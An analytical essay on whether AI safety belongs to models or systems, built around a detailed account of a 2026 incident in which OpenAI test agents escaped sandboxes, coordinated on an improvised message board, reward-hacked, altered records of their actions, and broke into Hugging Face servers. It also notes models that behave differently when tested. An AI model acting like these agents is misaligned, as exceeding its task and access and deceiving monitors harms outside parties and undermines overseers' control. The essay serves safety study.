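In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers expect too much from testing the model alone. They contend that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which isn't in the model's input, so the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Disinformation is similar, since someone can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

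Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the filters that scan incoming email. They still support red teaming, in which experts attack a model to test it, but as an early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They think outsiders should lead it, because a developer that discovers a dangerous use it can't prevent has to admit to releasing the model anyway.

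The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or its surroundings. Choosing between them takes skill, and he considers blanket statements against either unhelpful.

### What they disagree about

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in model tests, and they want models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful regardless of how they are used. O'Keefe accepts that many safety measures belong outside the model.

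Part of the dispute is about words. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception to their rule. They corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject has consented, but they added that refusing all nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, which developers can try to enforce in the model. O'Keefe would recommend the same thing, but the two sides define a model property differently. Safety counts as one here under O'Keefe's definition because it makes sense to act on the model, but not under Narayanan and Kapoor's because the model lacks the information to judge each case.

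The disagreement is over how often such a trade-off is worthwhile. Suppose stopping one harmful request is worth refusing up to 200 innocent ones. If 1 email request in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, a ban would block 999 innocent requests for each fraudulent one, which is too many. If 1 request in 4 for nude images is abusive, a ban would block only 3 innocent requests for each abusive one. The benefit of refusing also shrinks if the attacker can easily get the same thing elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to assess a model's *marginal risk*, the harm it adds to what was already possible, separately for each kind of misuse.

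It is harder to say whether testing the model alone is enough for biology. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that we could be sure a model couldn't help a bioterrorist only if it refused all bioengineering requests. They are right about certainty, but a narrower refusal could still stop some attackers. They also thought the information was already easy to find and the laboratory work was the hard part. They were judging the models of 2024, and new tests can overturn that judgement. Several developers now say their tests can't rule out a high risk of biological misuse.

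### Autonomous agents

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse. They thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents and to *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Both have become more important with the spread of autonomous agents, models that carry out many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

A fraudster can hide the purpose of an email from a model. But when an agent breaks into a company's server to complete a harmless task, no one has hidden the server's ownership from it. Developers can train models not to do this without making them much less useful, which supports O'Keefe. Yet an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and any other agents it encounters, so the same model may behave well in one product and badly in another, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

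Jordan's 2019 view that human-imitative AI was still far off is also out of date, since agents can now work for days on hard technical problems and find security flaws that human engineers have missed. But his main argument didn't depend on that forecast, because even a brilliant artificial geneticist could apply an old risk figure to images from a new scanner.

But capable agents do make his engineering problem harder, because they can find new channels of communication. An engineer who draws a diagram of a system usually assumes that its parts will communicate only through the channels the designers gave them.

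### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve secret data. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other.

Some of the agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also got into real systems during tests.

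METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

By then, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But many had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they got the flags. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got the flags, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

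OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four faults in the models' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. METR read the agents' reasoning text and found that many had written that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, but METR found none that tried to alert a person.

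Some of this behaviour came from training. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a hidden program but found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded it for doing so. This kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack.

No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents with the largest allowance for reasoning were also more likely to take part. All the agents could download software from the same internal service, which was connected to the internet. They used previously unknown security flaws to turn this service into both the message board and their way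 out of the test environment.

OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test. That is a large effect for something outside the model, but it may not be enough for a big test. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack something, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10 that do. Even one agent can matter, since a single agent started the main message board.

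An internal OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the download service in this way, and OpenAI says the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The service failed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. The leaders who handled that failure didn't know about the board or understand its importance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

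OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the claim benefits from hindsight because OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

The evidence about the models is stronger than the evidence about OpenAI. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, although AI agents did much of the reading and OpenAI could remove confidential details. The team did not have a remit to examine training, safeguards or OpenAI's response, so nearly everything known about them comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry would require interviewing staff, running the models involved and searching the training data.

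### Would a better model test have prevented it?

Some of the causes would have shown up in small tests. A tester could give one agent an impossible task and see whether it stops, or send it a message from an unknown agent telling it to break a rule. OpenAI now plans to train models on both situations.

No test of a single agent would have revealed how the message board grew. METR thinks the agents reached some results together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. For example, an agent can't normally see how its work is scored, because its run ends when it submits an answer. On the board, agents near the end of their runs volunteered to leave behind a small program that would report what the scoring software did. So testing agents one at a time underestimates what many agents can do together, even if it measures each one perfectly.

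No test of the models, alone or in groups, would have shown that a warning in June wouldn't stop the run. OpenAI could have learned this from a rehearsal in which it sent its staff a realistic alert and measured how long they took to shut down the test.

The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI treats its problem as mostly ordinary. The company's repairs include many ordinary ones, such as separate passwords and better alarms. These are worth making because several of the failures were ordinary too. But they don't change the models' willingness to join the attack, and agents that are good at finding unknown flaws may get past the new controls as well. OpenAI is also changing how it trains the models. It would need to test that change separately, in a much stronger sandbox with the new controls switched off.

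### If the system is responsible, who is?

One objection to the system view is that it spreads responsibility so widely that nobody is accountable. If the model, the sandbox, the alarms and the schedule together caused a harm, each team can blame the others. With a model test, the developer is at least clearly responsible for the result, because it made the model and the model either passed or failed.

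Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They think people believe safety is a property of models partly because that would make liability simple. A company would pay only if its model broke a safety guarantee. They call the question of responsibility without such guarantees "extremely messy". They suggest starting with the companies that host models, which could have a duty to monitor and report misuse. This follows the legal idea of the *least cost avoider*, which puts the duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A host can review hundreds of requests from one account, while the model has to judge each request as it comes.

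Kroll and colleagues argue, conversely, that fixing components, adding filters and asking users to watch for errors end up "laundering responsibility" onto front-line developers and customers, while the executives who set the deadlines go unnoticed. With Uber's test car, for example, it was easier to blame the operator than the managers who had removed her colleague from the car.

The incident at OpenAI supports both sides. One company controlled the models, the sandbox and the alarms, so there is little doubt which company was responsible. Within the company, though, different people knew different parts of what was happening, and no one put them together in time. OpenAI's new procedure is to specify which teams must respond to a misbehaving model and who may stop a test or approve its restart. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30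 minutes that the alarm was false.

A system analysis can therefore make responsibility clearer, but only if it concludes by naming who had the power to do what, rather than listing contributing factors. The law may still leave gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI used only internally.

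### Does the system view neglect very capable models?

Another objection is that people who study organisations may overlook dangers that come from the model itself. Kroll and colleagues are open to this objection because they explicitly reject questions of risk "from AI" and from hypothetical future inventions. They think such questions distract from how harm arises in real systems, and that AI is less novel than its developers suppose.

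Much of the Hugging Face incident fits their account. Shared passwords, missed warnings and a test that resumed too soon would be familiar to anyone who has studied the *Challenger* disaster. People could see without a theory of superintelligence that the agents shouldn't have shared a download service.

Unlike a faulty valve, the models looked for other ways to reach their goal and persuaded other models to help. They also interfered with the feedback that a system analysis relies on. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it studied, agents had altered the record of at least one action, so that they appeared to run one command while running another. These were small trials, apparently meant to fool the scoring program rather than people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the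 two are describing different records. Either way, a company that depends on such logs now has to test whether its models can change them.

Kroll and colleagues are right that the risk depended on the surroundings, but that doesn't make it wrong to ask about risk "from AI". Weaker models would probably have been safe in the same sandbox, and the same models might have been safe in a better one. When a harm requires both a capable model and a weak sandbox, a company can reduce the risk by working on either, and it has good reason to work on both if it isn't sure that either fix will work.

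### The Singapore Consensus

Many safety researchers already combine the two levels. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, developers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to update a shared list of research priorities. The resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities covers four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are in use, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. Preparing society became a separate area this year because incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

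The Consensus covers system safety as well as model tests, and lists the safety of the whole organisation among the topics that matter for every kind of risk, from cyberattacks to mental health. It also recommends that evaluators record the software around the model, the tools the model could use and why they think the result applies to real use. For open-weight models, it recommends testing the worst that someone could do by retraining them.

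Some models can now recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. This weakens model tests in particular, because a good score may reflect only how the model acts in tests. Watching the model in ordinary use partly solves this, but only after release.

A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including giving each agent only the access it needs and testing how groups of agents behave. It describes methods for groups as less mature than some of the others. It argues that no single company can ensure agents are safe, because developers, customers and cloud providers each control part of the system.

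The Consensus is still narrower than the sociotechnical view. It covers technical research but not policy research. It defines an "AI system" as a model with its interface, filters and other software, which is closer to a product than to a human-machine system. It is also a list of priorities, so it can't show which methods reduce harm.

### A rule for choosing the level

The cases in this debate suggest testing the smallest system that contains everything the claim depends on. To find that system, an evaluator writes down the claim, then changes one thing around the model at a time, such as its instructions, its tools, the number of agents or the people using it. The test should include anything that could reverse the decision if it changed.

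| Claim | Smallest adequate test |
|---|---|
| The model won't produce sexual images of children | The model, with people trying to get round its refusals |
| Publishing the weights won't give attackers a dangerous new ability | The model after hostile retraining, compared with what attackers can already do |
| Agents will stay within their task in a product | The model with the product's software, tools and safeguards, and with other agents if it can reach them |
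| Patients will choose the right care | Patients using the product |
| A new ranking will make a social network less hostile | Whole groups of connected users, followed for long enough for creators to adapt |

Under the rule, a bad result from a model test can be enough to delay a release, because the company would have to show that something else will reliably prevent the harm. A good result is enough by itself only if the claim doesn't depend on anything outside the model, as in the first row.

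It also shows when earlier test results no longer apply. Suppose an agent attacks outside systems in 5% of runs with bare instructions and in 0.05% of runs with a product's full safeguards. The lower figure is evidence about the product, but it provides little evidence about an internal test without those safeguards or about a stolen copy of the model.

But evaluators may not know what a claim depends on. Although OpenAI tested its sandbox before the incident, it didn't expect agents to use a software download service as a meeting place. Evaluators can reduce this risk by starting with one agent and few tools, then adding more in stages and checking for unexpected behaviour at each one. A company that finds such behaviour has to be willing to stop there, and OpenAI's staff decided against stopping on 27 June.
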